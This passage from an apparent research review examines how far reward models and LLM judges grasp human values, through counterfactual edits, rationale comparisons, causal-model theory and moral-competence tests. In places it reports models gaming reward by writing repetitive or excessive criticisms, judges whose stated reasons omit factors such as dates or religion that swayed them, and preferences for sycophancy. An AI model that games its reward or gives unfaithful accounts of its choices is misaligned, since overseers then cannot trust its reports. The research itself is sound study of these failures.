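In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model is shown two answers, told which one a reward model scored higher, and asked to propose features that might explain the difference. The researchers test each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. They then train the language model to favour features that pass both tests.

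In one example, the task is to sort a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit into predators and prey. The explainer suggested that the reward model scored one answer higher because of its bullet points or labels. Adding these to the other answer raised its score by 1.2 points, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by 0.8, so the suggestion passed the test.

For a reward model called FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of reasons from GPT-4o without this training. The same explainer did far better on another measure, for which He et al. showed a separate language model the two answers and one proposed reason, and asked which answer the reason favoured. In 91.6% of cases, it picked the answer that FsfairX had scored higher.

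The explanations predicted about 92% of the preferences, but fewer than half were confirmed when the researchers changed the feature they mentioned. The figures differ so much because an explanation can identify the preferred answer without naming anything that affected its score. If only the preferred answer has bullet points, "it uses bullet points" identifies it even if the reward model ignores bullet points.

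The 48% is only a rough guide to how many of the reasons are real. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so if edits moved the scores up or down at random, about a quarter of worthless reasons would pass both tests. A real reason can also fail because of a clumsy rewrite. Requiring reasons to pass both tests gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. If the rewriter always fixed typos, the fixes would help a worthless reason pass the first test but hinder it on the second.

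He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults in another reward model, RM-Mistral. They kept only the reasons that passed both tests and came from pairs where the model disagreed with human judges. These pointed to six faults, including a preference for padding and for answers that repeat the user's details back to them. They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model wrongly prefers answers with such features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting these faults.

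### Changing the model instead of the text

Rewriting always risks changing something else in the answer. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the text alone and changing how the reward model represents it. As *BiasReducer* (2026) sets out, many reward models calculate their score in a simple final step:

r = w · h + b

Here h is a long list of numbers representing the prompt and response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A feature such as hedging may correspond roughly to a direction in the space of h values. If removing that direction from h changes the scores, the model was using something that lies along it.

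Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. To find the direction for hedging, they took answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers stated plainly, and subtracted the average h of the second group from that of the first. Scaling the result to length one gives a direction p. They then replaced each h with

h − (p · h)p

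which removes everything that lies along p.

Hedging the correct answer originally lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction reduced this penalty. Afterward, the models still scored a plain answer above a hedged one on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but they scored the hedged one higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. The models seem to have encoded some information about when a claim was doubtful, which a general penalty for hedging had obscured.

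The results for length were more surprising. An older model favoured long-winded answers, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Removing the direction for length reduced both problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the direction for hedging left it at 70.1%. As with the retraining on counterfactual pairs, the features the models relied on changed much more than their accuracy.

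The method failed for sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems. This suggests that the models don't separate agreement with the user from signs of correctness clearly enough for removing one direction to fix the problem. A rewriting test could show that agreement raises the score, but not that it is hard to separate from signs of correctness.

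Researchers who intervene inside a reward model still have to choose the right thing to change. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with five surface features, such as length and exclamation marks. They then fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. For FsfairX, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%. Fixing a neuron's value is an intervention, but they chose the neurons by correlation. A neuron that is more active for long answers may represent thoroughness, and fixing its value would then remove information about a quality people want.

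Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the score is a weighted sum of these features:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. Developers can see which features raised an answer's score, and can change one weight without affecting answers in which that feature is inactive.

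Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from passages that activated it. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to calculations and programming. The second had a positive weight, so activating it raised the score. But it may not distinguish correct calculations from incorrect ones. To find out, researchers would still have to introduce a mistake into a calculation and see whether the score fell.

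Sparse autoencoders can also find features that nobody thought to test. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to look for safety-related features in a reward model, then checks them by altering the preference data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses one to detect features that make a model's preferences change when an answer is reworded but keeps the same meaning.

### What these tests can miss

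Some features are very hard to change on their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the length test with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a longer version that also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone could prefer the longer version for that advice rather than for its length. Making an answer vague has the opposite problem, because it removes information by definition.

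He and colleagues give an example in which an edit changes more than the intended feature. The question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the edit is meant to make the response answer directly before giving any context. The original answer says confusingly that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly" but can't naturally fly. The rewrite puts "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of this, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. The new answer is more direct, but it also rejects the false assumption much more clearly, so the test can't show which change raised the score.

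Human judgements of the same pairs help show whether a reward model is wrong to respond to a change. If a longer version of an answer contains useful advice, people should prefer it too, and a reward model that scores it higher has made no mistake. Without those judgements, a test shows only that the model is sensitive to the change. *DynaCF* (2026), for example, rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead goes from 1.2 points to −0.3, the change is 1.5 points and the preference has flipped. That would be a fault if the formatting was only decoration, but if the answer was a recipe and the rewrite ran all the steps together, many people would change their preference too.

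Fein and colleagues didn't need new human judgements for much of their work because they used questions with known answers. A reward model shouldn't choose a wrong answer to a mathematics problem because the correct one is wordy, whatever people think of long answers. Few questions about advice or humour have answers that are so clearly right or wrong.

Testers also tend to choose features that they can describe. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in strength, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. A person reading the answers might never think of this feature, and it would be hard to ask for a rewrite that changed nothing else. The correlation doesn't show that the style caused the higher scores.

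An average effect can be misleading even when the rewrites are perfect. A reward model might add a point for length when someone asks for a history of Rome and take one off when someone asks for the date of a battle. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the average treatment effect would be zero even though length affected every score. People may want this pattern, in which case training the model to ignore length would make it worse.

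Most of these experiments change things that usually shouldn't matter, such as padding or flattery. If a model understands values, its score should also move when a change affects people's reasons for preferring an answer. Crome trains reward models on changes that should matter, but relies on a language model to identify them. A stricter test would make such changes to new answers and ask the people concerned whether their preference had changed.

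## When a model gives reasons for its choice, are they the right reasons?

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can read them instead of inferring them from edited answers, and can check whether people had the same reasons. These checks have found many cases where a model made the right choice and gave poor reasons for it. But someone has to decide what the right reasons are, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its choice.

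### Knowing what and knowing why

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *ValueDCG*, made an early attempt to measure the two abilities separately. To test "know what", they gave a language model a sentence and asked whether it expressed a certain value, such as security or benevolence. To test "know why", they told the model the correct answer and set it three tasks:

- Explain why the answer is correct.
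- Rewrite the sentence so that it expresses the opposite value.
- Put forward a different reading of the sentence and argue against it.

GPT-4o graded each response from one to five, and the researchers put the average grade on the same scale as the share of correct answers. They then calculated

gap = |know-what score − know-why score|

and took a small gap as a sign of understanding.

But the gap is also small when a model does badly on both tests, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that scores 10 on each test has a gap of zero, while one that scores 95 and 80 has a gap of 15. The largest Llama 2 model had higher average scores than the smallest on both tests, with 51.5 against 45.3 for "know what" and 71.8 against 67.2 for "know why". But its average gap was also larger, at 26.0 against 23.4, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that models understand values less well as they grow.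 I think the separate scores suggest that larger models understand values better.

Those scores are more informative than the gap. On sentences about security, the largest model gave the right label only 14.3% of the time, worse than guessing among the three options, yet its explanations scored 70.0. The researchers had supplied the right labels, so the model could explain answers it would not have found itself. Even then, an explanation could fail to address the value in the label. In one example, someone tells their mother not to look after their child while high on cannabis, and the dataset labels this as an expression of power. The model's explanation was about responsible parenting and didn't mention power.

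### Right choices with the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares models' reasons with a reference rationale for each pair of responses. In its main example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response sympathises and offers a short list of suggestions. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A reward model correctly picks the first response, but the only reason it gives is that a bulleted list is easy to scan. The reference rationale is that the first response shows empathy.

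The paper calls this spurious correctness and measures how common it is among a model's right choices:

spurious correctness = (right choices whose rationale misses the reference reasons) / (all right choices)

It also reports a combined score, the share of all comparisons in which both the choice and the rationale are right. This equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). The table gives some results on HelpSteer3, the dataset in which several people judged each pair and explained their choices.

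| Model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The last two models are almost equally accurate. Qwen3-14B is a general language model from Alibaba, and RRM-32B is a specialised generative reward model. Lai and colleagues used each to train a policy, starting from the same language model with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both cases. On tests of mathematics, coding and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse. The two reward models differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this comparison can't show that RRM-32B's poor reasons caused the decline.

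The researchers also checked how well each score predicted the average test results of the trained policies. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the combined score, but these figures rest on only seven reward models. Six of them are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and versions of these two that the researchers trained further. The seventh, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the gap between the two correlations. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published scores, the correlation for accuracy rises to 0.81 and the one for the combined score falls to 0.90. The combined score keeps a clearer lead on the other two test sets, at 0.81 against 0.66 and 0.92 against 0.65. All of these recalculated figures are rough because they come from only six closely related models.

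### Why a right choice can be luck

A model choosing between two responses will be right about half the time even if it has no good reason for its choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics problems, where a right answer is usually good evidence of sound reasoning because there are so many possible wrong answers.

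A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a sound reason for its choice in a share g of comparisons and always chooses correctly when it does. Otherwise it tosses a coin. Then

accuracy = g + (1 − g)/2

If accuracy is 75%, g is 50%. Of every 100 choices, 50 are right for a sound reason and 25 are right by luck, so a third of the right choices are lucky. If the model took a mathematics test with the same accuracy, and each guess were among 1,000 possible answers, only about one in 3,000 of its right answers would be lucky.

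Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' criticisms of responses in HelpSteer3 with people's criticisms. When the models chose the right response, their criticisms were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. In one of the paper's examples, a model labelled two answers about the causes of the French Revolution factually correct and picked the better-structured one. A person had picked the same answer because the other one blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

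But luck can't explain all of RRM-32B's spurious correctness. With an accuracy of 74.7%, random guessing would produce a rate of about 34%, well below the 59% that Lai and colleagues found. The model seems to have used cues that correlate with people's choices, or to have written reasons that had little to do with how it chose.

### How many of people's reasons a model finds

People often have several reasons for preferring a response, and a model may find some of them and miss others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, therefore split the reasons into separate points. They had GPT-5 turn the human comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into lists of three to seven points each. The model under test gives five reasons for its choice. Another language model then matches these to the human points, using each reason at most once, and scores every match from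 0 to 1. The result, rationale consistency, is

average of (total score of the matches / number of human points)

Using each reason only once means that a vague remark such as "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for several points.

In one comparison, a user asks for powerful advertisements for something called Tips. The advertisements should say that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and they have a "count limit" of 100. People preferred response B. They noted that A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but found none. It praised B's emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and didn't check how long the advertisements were.

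This difference between the two models held across the whole test. Their accuracy was similar, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4.

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe models like o3-mini as "deceptively aligned". The term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different ones later. Nothing in these results suggests pretence, so "spurious correctness" is a better name.

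It is hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 is. When people have given seven points, a model limited to five reasons can't score above 0.71. More importantly, the list combines comments from several people, and any one of them might also have missed many of the others' points. To interpret the score, we would need to know how a new human judge would score on the same test. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini doesn't require that human score, because both models were scored against the same lists.

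### What training on reasons changes

Training a generative reward model only on whether its choices are right can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. They then trained another copy, rewarding it only when both the choice and the rationale were right. Its accuracy reached 76.3% and its spurious correctness fell to 29.2%.

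Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained a model on choices alone, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model had largely stopped citing specific evidence, presumably because finding evidence takes effort and a right choice earned the same reward either way.

| Training | Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency on creative writing |
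|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Choices only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Choices and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on reasons helped much less with creative writing, which was not part of the training data. It mostly prevented the decline that training on choices alone had caused.

The reward models trained on reasons also produced better policies. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy whose reward model was trained on choices alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a rise from 62.0% to 69.1% on a test of creative writing.

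These gains suggest that reasons contain information that helps a model choose well. This is unsurprising, because a label marking which of two responses is better contains at most one bit of information, far less than a paragraph of criticism. Some of the improvement in the R-Align experiments may also have come from imitating a stronger model, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales.

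A model rewarded for giving good reasons can also learn to game the reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues at first rewarded their model for the share of people's criticisms it found, and it learned to write far too many criticisms. After they changed the measure to penalise this, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasons alone, its choices stopped agreeing with the reasons it had just given. So a model can learn to write the reasons people would give without basing its choices on them.

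### Who decides what the right reasons are

In the R-Align study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, judged whether other models' rationales matched them, and was itself one of the models tested. It had by far the lowest spurious correctness on all three test sets. It may be the best at giving reasons, but a model is also likely to accept explanations that resemble its own.

When writing the reference reasons for HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro started from people's comments. For the other two test sets, it had only the label and instructions to explain why the preferred response was better, using minor differences in style if there were no important ones. In one of these sets, PPE human preference, the labels are votes by Chatbot Arena users, who gave no reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's own choices matched only 62.7% of these votes, so for more than a third of the pairs it wrote reference reasons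 for a choice it would not have made. This is a little like the choice-blindness experiments, in which some people defended an answer they had rejected.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with people's on 53 cases and found that they agreed closely. This supports the claim that Gemini can tell whether two rationales match, but it doesn't test whether the reference rationales are right. The researchers accept that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same choice, but they note that strong models from different developers also had low spurious correctness, which suggests that the reasons are fairly objective. That is some evidence, though models trained on similar text could also share an idea of what a good reason sounds like.

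Human reasons aren't a neutral standard either. Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 remove subjective, neutral or conflicting comments and keep only those that named a specific, fixable fault. This makes the comments easier to match, but it removes much of what people value. If someone preferred a letter of condolence because it felt warmer, their comment might be removed unless it named a fault in the other letter. The score therefore measures how well a model finds faults that people can describe and agree on.

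A model that doesn't give the same reason as the human judges may have found a better one, such as a false date that none of them noticed. The judges may also have left out the reason that mattered most to them, or been wrong about what it was. Even a wrong choice can rest on a sensible reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong choices almost always came with flawed criticisms, but they defined a flawed criticism as one that differed from the criticisms given by people who preferred the other response. A model with a good argument for the less popular response would nearly always fail that test.

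*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to evaluate rationales without reference rationales. It scores a rationale on whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether what it establishes is enough to support the choice. To test whether the support is enough, the researchers weight each criterion and ask whether the choice would still be right if everything the rationale left out counted against it.

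Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and formatting 0.3, and that response A's advantage on each can range from −1 to 1. A rationale that establishes only that A has perfect formatting leaves open the possibility that A is as inaccurate as it could be. The worst case is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

which favours the other response. If the rationale instead shows that A leads by at least 0.6 on accuracy and doesn't mention formatting, the worst case is

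0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.12

and the choice stands. A rationale like this would get credit even if no human judge had thought of it.

Training on these scores raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench to 76.2%, compared with 73.5% after training on choices alone. However, the researchers still have to set the weights, and they use a language model to judge which differences are important. If people care more about tone than the weights allow, a rationale about tone will look inadequate.

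Grading without a reference may also be less reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 of a model's criticisms by hand as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with these labels 73% of the time when it judged the criticisms directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with those people had made. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that language models overestimate how complete reasoning is when steps are missing, which is a problem for any method that relies on these models to check coverage.

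### Whether the stated reasons led to the choice

Even if a model's stated reasons match people's reasons perfectly, the model may not have chosen for those reasons. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant labels to pairs of responses to see whether the labels changed models' choices and whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one test, the labels dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o picked the first response by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change on creative writing was 71 points, and its explanations there never mentioned the dates either. Two of the six models often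 mentioned the dates on factual questions, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but rarely or never on creative writing.

A recent date could be a fair reason to trust an answer to a factual question, but then a faithful explanation would mention it. It is a much weaker reason to prefer one story to another. A bigger limitation is that the required format put the choice before the explanation. If the models followed that order, the explanation can't have produced the choice. Generative reward models write their reasons first, so they might do better.

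A model that reasons before it decides can still leave out a factor that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step reasoning of seven models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that affected the decision but that the models rarely cited as a factor. When they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

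In one such pair, the model treated an applicant's debts as too high relative to income in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though the figures were identical. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version, and might well pass a test that compared it with a reference rationale. But the effect was small, and the sentence about religion made no difference on the great majority of applications. The stated reasons may have been accurate in most of those cases.

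In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that models changed their verdicts less often when they had to commit to their evidence first. Five small language models compared pairs of summaries with the same meaning, which were falsely labelled as to which came from a language model and which from an older program. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed their verdicts 75% to 85% of the time. When the models first had to write notes that quoted the texts and could not be revised later, they changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time. The study covers only summaries and gives no margins of error, but it suggests that a model's reasons can constrain its choice if it has to settle them first.

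How faithfully a model explains its choices also depends on what influenced them and how the model was trained. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), other researchers found that rewarding only correct answers made models' reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing their accuracy. Rewarding only correct choices may therefore make a reward model's reasons both less like people's and less connected to its own choices.

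Unfaithful reasons can still be evidence that a model understands values. A model that can list what people would care about in a reply to someone who froze during a presentation has learned something about people's values, even if it chose the reply for its bullet points. But in RLHF the policy learns from the choices, so knowledge that appears only in the explanation won't improve it. Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects the choice by editing the responses, as they did with the explanations proposed for other reward models' scores. If the stated reason is a reply's sympathy, the model should choose differently when researchers move the sympathy to the other reply and leave the bullet points where they are.

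## Does a model carry a value over to new cases and new people?

A reward model that has learned why people in distress want sympathetic replies should still favour such replies in new cases where sympathy no longer correlates with length or formatting. On Hills's account, understanding why something is true requires this ability. A model that understands why one group has its preferences should also be able to predict what someone with different values would prefer, given a description of that person.

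### Why unfamiliar cases are better evidence

Suppose a model judges answers either by accuracy or by length, and we want to know which. In comparisons like its training data, the more accurate answer is also the longer one 95% of the time. A model that judges by accuracy will get all 20 of 20 such comparisons right. A model that judges by length has a 36% chance of doing the same, so a perfect score is only 2.8 times as likely if the model judges by accuracy.

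If length is unrelated to accuracy in 20 comparisons, a model that chooses by length has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, so a perfect score favours the accuracy explanation by about a million to one.

Changing the subject doesn't by itself make the test stronger. If we switched from medicine to gardening and the longer answers were still usually the more accurate ones, a model could still do well by picking the longer answer. Failures on new subjects are also harder to interpret than successes, because a model might know that people want accurate answers and still be unable to tell which answer about Mongolian tax law is accurate.

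### A theorem about adapting to change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which things affect which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict the results of interventions. They measure how well the agent does by its regret:

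regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

If the agent has no regret under any of the changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these changes.

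The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep getting good results when conditions change, an agent has to account for whatever directly affects the result, whatever affects those things, and so on.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an adviser must decide whether to warn a patient about ibuprofen. A warning is worth five points if ibuprofen would harm the patient and nothing otherwise. Leaving it out is always worth one point, because the answer is shorter. Let q be the chance that ibuprofen would harm someone whom we put on a certain medicine. We tell the adviser that we will put the patient on this medicine with probability p, and will otherwise make ibuprofen harmless to them. The warning is then worth 5pq points on average, so the best adviser gives it when

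5pq > 1, or p > 0.2/q

If the adviser starts giving the warning at p = 0.4, q must be 0.5. But suppose the medicine doesn't cause the harm, and ibuprofen harmed past patients on the medicine more often only because they were older. Putting someone on the medicine would then leave their risk at the general rate, say 25%, and the best adviser would start giving the warning only at p = 0.8. An adviser who mistook the correlation for a cause would give unnecessary warnings when p was between 0.4 and 0.8.

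The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The agent does well under every "local" intervention, which sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of these. The interventions cover all the variables in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe.
- The agent knows which change has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much causal knowledge.
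- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. An agent whose best decision never changed wouldn't need a causal model.
- The agent's decision doesn't alter the environment in ways that affect the result. Predicting a label meets this condition, but running a factory doesn't.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version without the last condition. The original theorem has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average.

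We can apply Richens and Everitt's theorem to a reward model by treating the judge's choice as the thing to predict. A reward model that predicted choices well under every change to the answers, the users and the judges would have to contain a causal model of how people choose. No test set covers anything close to that range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well under fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

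The theorem also implies that if a training method reliably produces agents that adapt to all these changes, its data must contain enough information to identify the causal structure. Ordinary preference comparisons usually contain too little, because they can't show whether length affects judges' choices or is only correlated with something that does. Developers therefore need data from interventions, or further assumptions about how people choose. A language model's earlier training on text about people may supply some of what is missing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

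Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. This is a claim about what information an agent's decisions contain, so Block's lookup table would understand in this sense if it had the right entries. This sense of understanding also covers causes that aren't reasons, such as the effect of position on which stockings shoppers chose.

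### Predicting what a described person would prefer

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use a description of a person to predict which answer that person would prefer. Each of its 288 imaginary users combined one of 18 sets of values, taken from respondents to the World Values Survey (an international survey of beliefs), with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as long or short answers and a warm or cold tone.

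GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions. In some pairs, the answers took opposite positions, for example on the importance of family, and in others they differed only in style. The researchers kept only questions where GPT-4.1 always chose the right answer when it saw just the relevant facts about the user. They then tested four general language models and two trained reward models on 165,888 comparisons.

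With no information about the user, the best model was right 42% of the time. With the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, it was right about 75% of the time. The researchers compare this with more than 99% when the profile contains only the relevant facts. The way they selected questions partly guarantees that figure, but it does show that the right answer could be worked out from the description. GPT-4.1 was not among the six models tested, so some of the gap may be due to weaker models rather than the difficulty of finding the relevant facts.

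When the profile described the user's values, GPT-4.1 Mini scored five or six points higher if it wrote out its reasoning before answering. One imaginary user said that God was not important in their life but also wanted children to learn traditional norms. Without reasoning, the model chose an answer that affirmed religious faith. With reasoning, it took the statement about God into account and chose an answer that acknowledged secular alternatives.

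Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between an answer that reflected the user's values in a style they disliked and one that used their preferred style but reflected the wrong values. On average, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points. They still favoured it when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the profile's length doesn't explain the result. But the instructions didn't specify whether values or style should come first, and there were no real users to ask. Some people might accept an opinion they mildly disliked to get a short answer, though probably fewer would on a question such as abortion.

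The models' default preferences also had a small effect on accuracy. Without a profile, all six tended to prefer answers with secular values, and with a profile they were usually one or two points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

### Working out which values matter

In the main test of *Personalized RewardBench*, models get no information about the person asking, so low scores don't show that they failed to use it. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria that describe what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The same model then got the highest scores as a judge, between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas, without seeing the criteria.

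The model could do better than chance because many people's criteria overlap with what anyone would want. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, and most people would prefer an answer that covered this to one that stuck to technical details. Human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of five on average, compared with about 4.9 for the others.

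The researchers then gave reward models ten of the user's earlier posts, which lowered their accuracy. Most reward models learn from prompts and answers alone, so old posts are unlike anything in their training. The researchers trained another model to infer the user's criteria from the posts. Giving reward models these inferred criteria restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original scores. When Gemini 3 Flash had the true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

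| Information about the person | EVALUESTEER | *Personalized RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 72–76% |
| Full profile or earlier posts | About 75% | Lower than with none |
| Relevant facts or criteria picked out | Over 99% | 98–99% |

The figures in each column don't all come from the same models, but both tests suggest that models are much better at applying a value already picked out for them than at working out which of a person's values matter for a new question. Applying the value was especially easy here because a language model had written one answer to fit it and the other to go against it. In ordinary use, a reward model has to work out which values matter itself, often with no information about the person.

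Neither test asked the people concerned which answer they preferred. The researchers assumed that people would choose the answer that fits the values they hold or the things they asked for. That assumption may not hold, because people sometimes turn down what they want for reasons a profile leaves out, as with the dinner guest who wanted the last apple.

### Imitating moral reasoning

Answers to moral questions are difficult to use as evidence that a language model understands values, because its training data contains a great deal of moral argument. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this difficulty the "facsimile problem". Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that a convincing answer to an ethical question may mirror patterns in the training data without any ethical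 reasoning.

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They propose adversarial tests to catch imitation and confirmatory tests to look for positive evidence of competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, the adversarial questions should be new to models and make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination that creates very unusual family relationships. A model that had only learned to associate such relationships with incest might condemn the insemination, even if no relatives had sex.

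The researchers also want to vary the details of each case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a model that understands the value should change its answer when that detail is added. It shouldn't change its answer because the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The wording and format of the question shouldn't matter either, yet some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

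MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a 2024 study of whether models apply general values to particular cases. In the study, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about moral principles and another about concrete situations. The models were fairly consistent within each questionnaire, but their answers about principles explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their answers about situations, compared with 17% to 38% for people. The gap suggests that these models had learned two ways of talking about morality without connecting them, although the connection was not very strong in people either.

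### Finding the morally relevant details

Written dilemmas usually include only the details that matter, so the reader doesn't have to pick them out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps models. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 dilemmas from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, explained how important each was and why, reached a conclusion, and suggested what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses on these five tasks.

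The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words, added irrelevant details, and included responses from professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people judged the results. The table covers the first task, finding the relevant features, and converts the estimates into the chance that someone would prefer the model's response to an ordinary person's.

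| Model | Published dilemmas | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
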